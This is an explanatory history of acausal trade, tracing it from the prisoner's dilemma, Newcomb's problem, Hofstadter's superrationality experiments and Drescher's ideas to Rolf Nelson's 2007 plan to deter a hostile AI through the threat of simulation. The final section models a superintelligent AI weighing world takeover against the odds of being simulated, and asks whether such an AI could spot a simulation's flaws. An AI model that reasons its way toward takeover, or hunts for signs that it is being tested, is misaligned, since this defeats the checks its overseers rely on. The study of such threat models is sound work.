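# How the idea of acausal trade arose and spread

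## What acausal trade means and what its history is written from

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot communicate with or affect each other. Each does something the other wants, because it predicts that the other will do the same in return. The idea developed from older puzzles in philosophy and game theory around 2009 on LessWrong, a community blog and forum about rationality. Later writers applied it to superintelligent machines and to civilisations too far apart for any signal ever to pass between them.

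Under the definition on LessWrong's wiki, the two agents may lack even direct evidence of each other's existence, which removes nearly everything ordinary trade relies on. *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a forum post for newcomers, describes two points of contact in ordinary trade. The parties learn what each wants (initiation) and later check that the other has delivered (verification). Reputation and the courts discourage cheating, since a shopkeeper who sends out bad goods loses customers or gets sued. An acausal trader can't punish a partner in these ways and will never find out whether the partner cheated. It can rely only on its prediction of what the partner will do and its belief that the partner is predicting it too.

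The post illustrates this with a student of history who learns of a civilisation that cared about apples in particular places and would pay for them with donations to charity. The student puts an apple in the right spot and trusts the civilisation's descendants to pay. One reader objected that the example still involves ordinary causation, because the descendants will presumably look for the apple before they donate. If nobody ever looks, placing the apple has no effect on whether they donate, so the student seems to have no reason to do it. The reader's answer was that what the descendants expect of the student must somehow depend on what the student really does. Most of the dispute about acausal trade is about how that dependence could work, which philosophers had already been debating for decades in two other puzzles.

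### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, studied the first of these puzzles in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also has a version about trade, which fits better here. Bill owns a blue cap but would rather have a red one, and Rose, whose cap is red, would rather have a blue one. Each must decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to keep their cap or give it away. If each values their own cap at 1, the other's at 2, both together at 3 and no cap at 0, the payoffs are those in the table, with Bill's listed first.

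| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill ends up with 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If Rose keeps, he ends up with 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Bill gets one more unit by keeping whatever Rose does, and the same holds for her. So both keep their caps and get 1 each, though a swap would have given them 2 each. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and keeping "defecting", and say defection *dominates* cooperation.

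Bill and Rose play only once, so neither can punish the other's defection in a later round. They also have no contract that would punish it, as they might in a market. This makes the one-shot game the natural model for traders who will never meet.

Suppose that Bill and Rose think very much alike, and let *p* be the probability that Rose's choice matches Bill's, whichever choice he makes. If Bill treats his own choice as evidence about hers, giving is worth 2*p* to him on average, and keeping is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*. Giving is worth more when *p* is above three quarters. At 90 per cent, for example, giving is worth 1.8 and keeping 1.2. But Bill's choice doesn't affect Rose's. If her chance of giving is fixed, he still does one unit better by keeping his cap. The two calculations use the same payoffs but differ over whether Bill should let the probability of Rose's giving vary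 with his own choice when he has no influence on it.

Acausal trade requires more than this. Bill and Rose are near-twins in the same position, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already coined the term "superrationality" for choosing on the assumption that equally rational players will choose alike. Acausal traders may have very different minds and goals, so neither can simply infer the other's choice from its own.

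### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought up the other puzzle. It reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already guessed which the agent will choose, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it guessed the opaque box alone, or nothing if it guessed both. The agent knows all this.

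| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take two boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two theories of rational choice lead to opposite choices. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), one should choose the act that, taken as evidence, makes good outcomes most probable. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take two get $11,000, so an evidential theorist takes one. With these sums, the same choice follows whenever the predictor is more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

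Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and the agent can't change that now. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, so the causal theorist takes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, from efficacious acts, which help to produce one.

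In the late 1970s, several philosophers, including David Lewis, noticed that a prisoner's dilemma between twins is a Newcomb problem for each player. If each player chooses between sending the other $1,000,000 and keeping $1,000, each faces the same payoffs as in the table above, with the other player's decision in place of the predictor's. Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that the two puzzles differ in important ways, but the theorists of acausal trade built on the similarity. If no signal can pass between the two players and each is good at predicting the other, the result is an acausal trade.

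The usual case for taking one box is that people who do so end up rich. Causal theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. They can even grant that, before the predictor comes along, it would be wise to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking both is rational once the boxes are on the table. A similar dispute arises over whether a party to an acausal trade might back out at the last moment. The answer on LessWrong's wiki is that a good enough partner will have predicted that too. This explains why a predictable cheat finds no partners, but it doesn't persuade a causal theorist, who agrees about the cheat's prospects but points out that by the last moment the partner's action no longer depends on anything the cheat does.

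Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on a hundred questions for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to a breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31 per cent of the 1,071 philosophers counted for this question favoured taking one box and 39 per cent favoured taking two. Among the 48 decision theorists, 21 per cent favoured one box and 73 per cent favoured two. That sample is small, and a poll doesn't settle an argument, but most specialists evidently reject the choice that acausal trade seems to call for. The forum writers who developed the idea of acausal trade sided with the one-boxers. Some of them also thought EDT was the wrong reason for taking one box and built their own theories, including the updateless decision theory of Wei Dai, a computer engineer who appears often in this history.

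### The traders and the gaps between them

Many of the traders in this literature are machines, partly because trade of this kind needs very good predictors. On the forums, a *friendly AI* is a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, that shares human values, and an *unfriendly AI* is a superintelligent AI that does not. The stock example of an unfriendly AI is the *paperclip maximiser*, which values only the number of paperclips in existence. It is a convenient trading partner for a thought experiment because anyone who suspects that it exists knows to offer it paperclips.

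Something must also keep the traders apart. Sometimes distance is enough, because nothing travels faster than light and two civilisations can be so far apart that neither will ever receive a signal from the other. Some authors instead use the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own history. These histories, usually called *Everett branches* after the physicist Hugh Everett, no longer interact once they have separated. *Multiverse* here means any reality big enough to hold many civilisations that can never meet. A single universe counts if it is large enough, so a reader who doubts many-worlds can still take acausal trade seriously.

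The argument can change depending on how completely the parties are separated. *Acausal Trade*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself in the next room with one against a copy in the next universe. The two players in neighbouring rooms will interact after both have decided, while those in different universes never will. The post's author had a simple way of breaking acausal trade that worked only against the copy in the next universe.

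### The record

Very little of this history began in journals. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* covers seven venues, starting with the Cypherpunks mailing list in 1994 and ending with LessWrong and its wiki from 2009. The others are the Extropians, everything-list and SL4 mailing lists and a venue called crypto-optimization. The timeline's compiler warns that it mostly includes threads Dai started and will miss some of his substantive posts in other people's threads. These omissions matter because much of the thinking about acausal trade happened in replies.

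LessWrong became the main venue soon after it opened. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in March 2009 with his earlier essays from the blog Overcoming Bias as its first content. A year later Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, told everything-list, the mailing list he had started, that he now did most of his online discussion on LessWrong, where he liked the voting and threaded comments, and invited its members to join him. He also wrote that he had visited the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had founded, for a small workshop on decision theory. Many people there had followed everything-list for years and were receptive to the "ultimate ensemble", an idea popular on the list, which is roughly the view that all possible universes exist. The post is good evidence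 of how ideas travelled from one group to the other, though it doesn't report what anyone said at the workshop.

Where posts survive with their dates, readers can trace an argument closely, sometimes to a single phrase. For example, the edit log of an encyclopaedia entry by Pablo, MichaelA and Gertler (2020) shows how its definition of acausal trade changed. Aaron Gertler's first version, from December 2020, described it as cooperation between agents who predict each other's decisions accurately enough, which would also cover two old business partners. Three months later, MichaelA added the missing condition that the agents cannot causally affect each other. In March 2023, Pablo adopted wording from LessWrong's wiki because it was clearer. The wiki text began as Fox's *Acausal trade* (2012), and *Gems from the Wiki* lists eight other people who edited it, so a sentence in it may not be Fox's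 or reflect what all nine believed.

Other parts of the record have been harder to access. Yudkowsky deleted one much-discussed post in July 2010, and it can now be read only in copies. The archive of the Extropians list was online for years, but a setting kept search engines out until Dai made a mirror of it. In the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI, Dai asked why Muehlhauser had described the list's oldest posts as private.

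Later writing on acausal trade looks more academic but relies on the same material. The working paper *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) has equations and a related-work section, like a journal article, but it ranks a 2017 sequence of posts by Stuart Armstrong as its most important predecessor. *Acausal normalcy*, a forum post, cites a 2019 paper from the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* and a 2023 LessWrong post side by side for the same kind of proof.

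Dates on posts are poor evidence of who thought of something first, so "first" in this history can only mean first in surviving writing. In 2009 Dai asked Yudkowsky why he had not said earlier that his timeless decision theory mainly concerned logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what a computation will output. Yudkowsky quoted the question at the top of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, his first summary of the theory. He replied to Dai that he had been saving the idea for a PhD thesis or other publication and using it to test would-be AI researchers. He plainly had the theory before he posted it, but the posts don't show how long before. In April 2010, Gary Drescher, whose 2006 book anticipated some of these ideas, proposed a well-known problem about agents who simulate their predictors. The problem reached LessWrong later, from a smaller mailing list, and Drescher then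 said that he had distilled it from cases Dai and others had already discussed.

The record also doesn't show whether an argument is sound. Forum votes measure what forum readers liked. Journal decisions are better evidence, but they reflect more than soundness. For example, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares submitted "Functional Decision Theory", a paper on a successor to timeless decision theory, to a philosophy journal. One referee recommended accepting a resubmission after major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round and still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it. The referee then published the report as *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why the theory has a hard time gaining traction in academic philosophy and why it is wrong, treating these as separate points.

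## Thought experiments and one informal experiment before 2009

The argument that similar reasoners should cooperate without contact is more than forty years older than LessWrong. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traced it to a 1966 book by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Just as two good students who do the same sum will get the same answer, two good reasoners in the same prisoner's dilemma should reach the same decision. That leaves only two outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is better for both players, so each should cooperate.

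Rapoport did not press the argument and later preferred another solution to the dilemma. The philosopher Lawrence Davis took it more seriously, in 1977 and again in 1985. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), he held that under certain conditions rational players should cooperate even in a game played only once. Terence Horgan discussed the argument in 1981. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld credits Davis and Horgan with having the basic idea before Hofstadter named it.

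Meanwhile, other writers were comparing the dilemma with Newcomb's problem. In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975), the political scientist Steven Brams called the dilemma a "symmetricized" Newcomb problem. He thought the players could escape the dilemma if each could predict the other, with one acting as leader and the other as follower. Lewis published his own comparison in 1979.

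The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generalises the comparison to a game in which each player either gives the other an amount *m* or keeps a smaller amount *t*. If *p* is again the probability of a match, giving is worth *pm* on average and keeping is worth (1 − *p*)*m* + *t*, so giving is worth more whenever *p* is above ½ + *t*/2*m*. If *m* is much larger than *t*, the players need only be slightly more likely to match than not. This fits Lewis's conclusion that evidential and causal decision theory disagree in fairly ordinary situations, not only in stories about uncanny predictors.

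Lewis was a causal decision theorist, and the comparison gave him no reason to cooperate. It implies only that people who take one box should cooperate with a twin and people who take two should defect.

### Hofstadter's letter

Hofstadter put the question to twenty friends and wrote about it in his *Scientific American* columns of June and September 1983, which *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints. He sent them all the same letter, asking each to telephone him that day with a "C" for cooperate or a "D" for defect, without consulting anyone. The answer would count as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. For each pairing, the magazine would pay both players $3 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player would get $5 and the other nothing. Hofstadter told his friends to aim for as much money as possible for themselves, and not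 to worry about whether anyone else got more.

| Moves | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 cooperate | $57 | – |
| 19 cooperate, 1 defects | $54 | $95 |
| 6 cooperate, 14 defect (the actual result) | $15 | $43 |
| All 20 defect | – | $19 |

If *k* of the other nineteen cooperate, a player gets 3*k* dollars by cooperating and 19 + 4*k* by defecting. Defecting therefore always pays more, by 19 + *k* dollars.

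Hofstadter nevertheless thought the right answer was C. He argued that if reasoning alone determines the answer, it must be the same for everyone, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So either all rational players choose C or all of them choose D. A player who sees this only has to compare the $57 each player gets if everyone chooses C with the $19 each gets if everyone chooses D.

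He knew this sounded like a belief in telepathy, and asked readers to imagine that the other players' answers were already on the table in sealed envelopes. If the envelopes contain answers to the division problem, a pupil who first writes 49 and then corrects it to 39 will now expect to find 39 in the other envelopes too, although their contents haven't changed. Hofstadter thought a player who reasons her way from D to C should revise her expectations of the others in the same way.

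This also gave him an answer to someone who becomes convinced that everyone will cooperate and then decides to take advantage of it. If that last step is good reasoning, the others will take it too, and she will have no cooperation to exploit. He compared her to a music lover who wants to hear one concert and get a report on another from a friend with identical tastes. Their identical tastes would make the friend's report valuable, but they also mean that the friend will go to the first concert too.

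Rationality was not quite enough for this. Each player also has to rely on the others to be rational, to rely on everyone else to be rational, and so on. Hofstadter called reasoners who rely on one another in this way *superrational*.

### What his friends did

Fourteen of the twenty defected. David Policansky and Dorothy Denning pointed out that defecting pays more whatever the others do. Sidney Nagel had lost sleep over wanting to cooperate, but couldn't justify it when his choice would have no effect on anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, known for his research on cooperation in repeated dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner got into an endless regress of guesses about guesses, said it was like Newcomb's paradox, and defected with a sigh.

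None of the cooperators Hofstadter quoted gave the superrational reason for cooperating, and he complained that their reasons were the wrong ones. Chris Morgan had tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person swindled into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than the swindler who sold it. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to list him as a defector.

Scott Buresh came closest to it. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. He then worked out that he would make far more money against such a group by defecting, so he defected. He had treated his wavering, but not his final decision, as evidence about the others, and Hofstadter thought this was his mistake.

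Both sides can use the result. Hofstadter could say that the defectors got $43 each, when they would have got $57 if everyone had cooperated. But any defector who alone had switched to C would have received $18, since only six other people were cooperating.

The test was very small, the players were all friends of the experimenter, and there was no comparison group, such as people who had read the superrational argument before choosing. Hofstadter later wished he had added a paragraph telling the players that they were all very rational and all knew it. By his own account, the argument applies only where people can rely on one another to follow it. The fourteen defections therefore don't refute it as a claim about ideal reasoners, but they do count against assuming that intelligent people reason that way.

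With these payoffs, a player who treats her choice as evidence of what the others will choose should cooperate only if each of them is more than about 71 per cent likely to match it. Two players picked at random from the twenty would have made the same choice 56 per cent of the time. They would have matched about as often if each player had independently had a 70 per cent chance of defecting. One round can't establish how closely these people's decisions were linked, but there is no sign of a close link in the results.

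A sceptic drew a stronger conclusion in *Superrationality*, a May 2006 post to the Extropians' mailing list. The sceptic thought that if the logic were sound, people would know by now, but Hofstadter had failed to persuade his own friends and colleagues, and twenty years later no experts were using the idea to analyse games or economic problems. The lack of expert use is some evidence against the idea, because economists had strong reasons to adopt a good solution to the prisoner's dilemma. Hofstadter's failure to persuade his friends is much weaker evidence, because most of them were answering a letter that did not contain the argument.

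The more serious problem is that Hofstadter assumes there is only one rational choice. Bob Wolf, a mathematician who specialised in logic, told him that the dilemma was a paradox with no rational solution and that he would "therefore" play D. Hofstadter objected to the "therefore", with some justification, but Wolf's inconsistency does not show that a rational solution exists. Oesterheld avoids the problem by relying on similarity instead. If two people think alike, one person's choice is evidence about the other's, whether or not either is reasoning correctly. The argument then depends on how alike they are, and Oesterheld, who based his own "donation game" on Hofstadter's letter, doubts that the link between people's choices is often strong. Even if he received such a letter himself, he would not infer the others' choices from his own with near certainty.

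Wolf also invented a game in which players have to worry about other people's mistakes. Twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. To Hofstadter's amazement, Wolf said he would push. If the others decide independently, holding back pays more on average only when each of them is at least 89 per cent likely to hold back too. Hofstadter worried that a small doubt could grow, since a player who notices herself wavering will conclude that the others are wavering too. The similarity between players that supports cooperation in his argument can therefore also spread doubt.

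### The Luring Lottery

Hofstadter ended his June column with a lottery open to anyone. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. People could enter as many times as they liked by writing the number of entries they wanted on a single postcard. A card marked "100" counted as a hundred entries, which made it a hundred times as likely to win as a card marked "1" but also reduced the prize.

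Here superrational players can't all take the same action. If nobody enters, nobody wins, and if everyone enters, they destroy most of the prize. They need one or two people to enter, but people in the same position who reason in the same way have no grounds for choosing which. Hofstadter's solution was for everyone to roll a die and enter only if a particular face comes up, so that they all reason identically but chance makes their actions differ.

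He guessed that about 10,000 readers had thought the column through. For that many players, the best die has about 6,667 faces, which produces one and a half entries on average. There is a 22 per cent chance that nobody enters, but the expected prize is close to $520,000, or about $52 for each player. If all 10,000 had sent in a single entry, the prize would have been $100, worth an average of one cent each. Dice don't help in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate with probability *q*, each can expect 1 + 3*q* − *q*² dollars under Hofstadter's payoffs, which is highest when *q* is 1.

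A player who gets a bad roll will be tempted to enter anyway, since otherwise she has no chance of winning. Hofstadter answered that someone who ignores a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die. For people who didn't trust themselves, he imagined a button that would roll the die and act on the result at once. The button would work, but it is much less clear whether a player without one has any reason to hold back after a bad roll. A causal decision theorist would say that she has none.

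More than 2,000 postcards arrived, 1,133 of them with the number 1. Another 33 people wrote a million, nine wrote a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) and fourteen wrote a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros). Others used mathematical logic to define numbers so large that Hofstadter couldn't tell which was the largest. The prize was effectively zero. Hofstadter had expected this, so he had been sure the lottery was no risk to the magazine.

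The lottery reached far more people than the letter, but it is a worse measure of superrationality. Almost everyone who followed Hofstadter's policy would have rolled the wrong face and sent nothing, making them indistinguishable from readers who weren't interested. Only a few wrote to say that their roll had kept them from entering. The postcards therefore can't be used to estimate how many people were trying to follow the policy, though they do show that a small number of careless or mischievous players can ruin this sort of arrangement for everyone.

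### Drescher's acausal means and ends

The philosopher Leslie (1991) imagined a universe with two matching halves, each containing a double of the same person. Someone who wants a bird killed in the other half can throw a stone at one in their own, because their double is bound to do the same. Leslie called this "quasi-causing". He admitted that it was not true causation but thought it just as good for guaranteeing that something gets done. He also thought that Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points about the prisoner's dilemma.

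Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) based a theory of ethics on this kind of relation. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) explained the main steps to an audience at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI.

Drescher first explained what a choice is. He described a computer program that runs a small virtual world and determines everything that will ever happen there. A creature in that world works out that moving one way would get it some fruit and moving the other way would send it off a cliff, and it goes for the fruit because of this calculation. Drescher counted the calculation as a choice, even though its result was inevitable. He compared it to adding up a list of numbers, which isn't pointless just because the total is already determined.

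Drescher next looked for an act that serves as a means to something it does not cause. Suppose our universe is deterministic. Either the laws of physics lead from its complete state a billion years ago to Drescher's right hand being up now, or they don't. If he wants that past state to have been one that leads to his hand being up, he only has to raise his hand. Doing so doesn't change the past or send anything back in time, but if he raised his hand, the past state would have been of that kind, and if he didn't, it wouldn't have been. Drescher argued that a chooser should be guided by this "would be if" relation, which usually follows cause and effect but sometimes doesn't.

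Newcomb's problem is such a case. Drescher's predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the world and simulates what will happen. Taking one box is then a means to the past state from which the predictor foresaw that choice, and so to the million dollars. He drew the same conclusion when both boxes are transparent and the agent can already see the million, provided the predictor puts it there only for people who would leave the other box. This is close to Hofstadter's bad roll, since the agent has to pass up money after learning that it is available. Drescher conceded that he couldn't decisively argue for something so counter-intuitive in a short talk, and only pointed out that people who disagree with him would never see the million.

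He then applied the idea to a prisoner's dilemma between two people who are alike in that both can find the correct solution and each knows the other can. Mutual cooperation pays $99 each and mutual defection $1 each. A lone defector gets $100 and the other player nothing. If one of them were to cooperate, cooperation would be the correct solution, and the other would cooperate too. Cooperating is therefore a means to the other's cooperation, though not a cause of it. Cooperation is much easier to justify with Drescher's payoffs than with Hofstadter's, because a player who treats her choice as evidence of the other's needs only a 50.5 per cent chance that their choices match, rather than 71 per cent.

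Drescher's last step extended the argument to ethics by dropping the requirement that the person one helps be the person who helps in return. Suppose Ann can help Ben, Ben can do nothing for her, and Carl can help Ann. Ann's decision about Ben may mirror Carl's decision about her. If so, she has a reason to help Ben even if Carl never finds out, and even if she already knows that Carl has helped her. This is *subjunctive reciprocity*, the idea that one has reason to treat others well because they would treat one well if the same reasoning governed them. Drescher noted that it is close to the Golden Rule and to Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. The difference is that Ann is still pursuing her own goals.

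Drescher acknowledged that the argument assumes perfectly rational people who know that the others are perfectly rational. He hoped that a weaker link would hold between ordinary people and still justify cooperation, but he knew of no satisfactory treatment of the question.

### Correlation and control

A causal decision theorist will say that this reasoning confuses correlation with control. People carrying umbrellas are a sign of rain, but leaving an umbrella at home doesn't prevent it. In the same way, Ann's kindness may be a sign of Carl's without influencing it, so she is better off keeping her money whatever Carl does.

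Drescher replied that this argument proves too much. In a deterministic world nobody can alter anything that will ever happen, including their own next movement, yet it would be silly to walk off a cliff for that reason. He thought the intuition behind such fatalism also makes it seem futile to act for the sake of the million dollars or another player's cooperation. He also rejected the complaint that Newcomb's problem punishes rational people, like an exam in which only wrong answers earn marks. He said the agent knows about the rigging before choosing and can take it into account.

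The reply works against a fatalist, but a causal theorist isn't one. The creature in the virtual world gets the fruit by moving towards it, which is ordinary causation, so a causal theorist can agree that its choice matters and still refuse to extend the point to Carl. The raised hand is a better example for Drescher, because neither the act nor the past state can occur without the other. But that is true only because he defined the past state by what his hand would do later. No such definition connects two people's decisions, and the two sides disagree about whether those decisions are connected closely enough.

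He also needs a way to separate Carl's kindness from the weather, since both are correlated with something Ann might do. A full theory of the "would be if" relation would provide one, but he said he hadn't presented such a theory. He described the account in his book as a sketch that could be seen as a modified form of evidential decision theory, and hoped that Yudkowsky and others would produce something more rigorous.

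Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a prisoner's dilemma. Haji (1989), in *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*, requires that each player would choose the same thing whatever the other chose. Drescher's mirror-image players don't meet this condition, because each would have chosen differently if the other had. Under this definition, Drescher can't claim to have solved the prisoner's dilemma, though he could reply that the name doesn't matter if people are sometimes in the situation he describes.

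### Partners with different goals

Accepting every step of Drescher's argument does not yet give someone a theory of trade. His players and Hofstadter's are in matching positions and choose between the same two moves, so a player can find out what the others will do by examining her own reasoning. But if one party wants paperclips and the other wants works of art, cooperating means that the art lover makes paperclips and the other party makes art. The art lover has to know that somebody wants paperclips and judge how many would be a fair return for the art, and she can't work out either from her own tastes. Subjunctive reciprocity allows for a partner who can't repay, but it still requires each person's decision to mirror someone else's.

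Moral philosophers had been working on bargains between people who want different things. Thomas Hobbes saw the basic problem in the seventeenth century. If two people agree to act one after the other, the first has no assurance that the second will keep the bargain. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to compel them both.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive morality from what rational, self-interested people would agree to. Haji illustrates the obstacle with two robbers who promise each other before the crime that neither will confess. Once the police have them in separate cells, each does better by confessing, so the promise makes no difference to someone who picks whichever act benefits him most. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a *constrained maximiser* instead, someone who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep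 them too. His reason was that others will make bargains with her that they would refuse to someone less reliable. Haji judged this defence flawed and concluded that people may sometimes have to act either immorally or irrationally.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a case that later decision theorists call *Parfit's hitchhiker*. A man stranded in the desert offers a passing driver a reward for taking him home, to be paid on arrival. He is a hopeless liar, and the driver will take him only if she believes he will pay. Once he is home, he has nothing to gain by paying. But if he is the sort of person who wouldn't pay, she will see it and leave him in the desert.

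The hitchhiker and the driver want different things and needn't think alike, so their bargain is much closer to trade than anything in Hofstadter's letter. It works because the driver can judge from the hitchhiker's face whether he will keep his word. A program that could read another program's code would have a similar advantage. Gauthier's constrained maximisers also need some way to tell whom they are dealing with, which two parties who will never meet don't have.

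## Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal to deter a hostile AI by simulation

Two parties who will never meet could still make a deal if one could simulate the other and watch what it does. In August 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested on the SL4 mailing list that humanity might use this idea to deter a hostile AI. If people build a friendly AI, it could simulate hostile AIs that might have been built instead and reward the ones that spare humanity. A real hostile AI couldn't be sure it wasn't one of these simulations, so it might spare humanity too.

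The philosopher Adam Elga had published a similar case in 2004, with a human in place of the AI. Dr. Evil, safe in his fortress, learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate, and Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil should surrender. Nelson guessed in a 2007 post on his blog, *Adam Elga on deterrence*, that Elga himself wouldn't surrender.

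### The promise

Nelson reduced the future to two scenarios. In one, a friendly AI arrives in 2040 and all is well. In the other, people accidentally release a hostile AI that year whose only goal is to carry out some calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It has absorbed the internet and invented self-replicating nanobots, and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone as a side effect. Nelson assumed that nothing anyone did in 2007 could make the good scenario more likely, and asked what a person could still do that year to stop the hostile AI.

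His answer was to make a public and credible promise. If the friendly AI arrives, Nelson will ask it in about 2050 to create a copy of the hostile AI, with the same goals, beliefs and observations the original would have had. The copy will run until it believes it is about to destroy humanity. If it goes ahead, Nelson will switch it off before it can calculate C. If it instead makes itself friendly and finds a harmless way to calculate C, he will let it finish. The hostile AI of 2040 will have read this promise online, and won't know whether it is the original or the copy.

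Giving the hostile AI a calculation as its goal helps the argument. A simulated calculation is still a calculation, so the copy has as much to lose as the original. The calculation is also finite, so a friendly AI can let the copy finish it.

Nelson thought a superintelligent AI would be better than he was at designing promises. He therefore made a second-order promise to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then to act as if he had made that one in 2007. In November he developed this on his blog into an "Open Promise" that other people could make too. The chosen promise must use no more than about one part in 100,000 of humanity's future resources, require nothing blatantly unethical, and improve humanity's prospects by at least one part in 100,000, for example by cutting the risk of destruction from 50 per cent to just under 49.9995 per cent. If no promise meets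 these conditions, people who made the Open Promise have no obligation. A hostile AI reading the Open Promise would have to work out what the friendly AI would choose.

The two AIs belong to different possible futures and can't signal to each other. Their only connection is the promise, which was made in the past they share. Still, Nelson's argument requires less of the hostile AI than Drescher's would. An AI that follows causal decision theory can reason that if it is in a simulation, attacking humanity will cause someone to switch it off. It has to accept that it may be the simulated copy, but it doesn't have to treat its choice as evidence about anyone else's.

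### When sparing humanity pays

In October 2007 Nelson illustrated the choice with numbers, using AIXI-tl, a version of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reasoning machine. He assumed that AIXI-tl could expect a reward of 1 if it took over the world with no other AI around, and 0.999 if it took over but left people alone wherever it safely could.

| | AI is real | AI is in a simulation |
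|---|---|---|
| **Takes over regardless of people** | 1 | 0 |
| **Spares people** | 0.999 | 0.999 |

If *s* is the probability that the AI is in a simulation, ruthlessness is worth 1 − *s* on average and sparing people is worth 0.999, so the AI should spare people whenever *s* is above 0.001. More generally, it should spare them when doing so sets back its goal by less than the probability of being in a simulation times what it would lose there by being ruthless. If the probability is 1 per cent, ruthlessness is worth 0.99 and the deterrent works, but if it is one in 10,000, ruthlessness is worth 0.9999 and the deterrent fails.

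The less an AI is asked to give up, the lower the probability of being in a simulation needs to be for it to comply. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) suggests that an AI could spend a millionth of its resources on behaving benevolently. If its reward is proportional to its resources, a roughly one-in-a-million chance of being in a simulation would be enough to justify this. An AI that controlled a galaxy would still leave humanity the energy of some 100,000 stars.

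To show where the probability might come from, Nelson imagined Alice and Bob tossing a coin to decide who would build the first powerful AI. Alice would build a friendly one, while Bob would try to do the same but build AIXI-tl by mistake. Before the toss, Alice would announce that if she won, her AI would build AIXI-tl and feed it exactly what it would have observed had Bob won. AIXI-tl would therefore exist and receive the same inputs whoever won.

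AIXI-tl explains its observations by looking for short programs that would produce them, and each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. The two explanations differ in little more than whether AIXI-tl is the first or second powerful AI ever built, so they should be about equally long. Alice's plan works as long as the simulation explanation is at most about ten bits longer, since ten extra bits divide the odds by 1,024.

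This result depends on an unusual feature of AIXI-tl, which treats any future it can't compute as one with no reward. It would therefore disregard the simulation unless it could predict everything Alice's AI would do. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson gave AIXI-tl as an example of an AI that might be impossible to deter, because it can't act constructively once it knows of computers as powerful as itself.

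### Would a hostile AI believe it?

Nelson called the plan a possible last line of defence and thought it would probably fail. He admitted that no human would accept the argument. People who read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case that we may be living in a computer simulation go on living as before, but Nelson hoped that a machine might respond differently. Bostrom later discussed a related idea under the name "anthropic capture". *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes giving AIs a worldview in which they live in a simulation whose value lies in training humanity, so that harming people makes the simulation more likely to be shut down. This deterrent also depends on how strongly the AI believes it is in such a simulation.

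When LessWrong users discussed Nelson's proposal in 2010, one critic thought that a very capable AI might notice small flaws in a simulation, or work out that detailed simulations would take too many resources in its universe. Another commenter replied that an AI inside a simulation has never seen reality and so doesn't know how much detail to expect. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) partly supports this reply. It argues that simulations indistinguishable from reality are possible for at least some AI agents, and that such an agent could know all about them and still be unsure whether it was in one. This makes Nelson's premise coherent, but it doesn't show that a simulation could fool a superintelligence that has taken over a planet.

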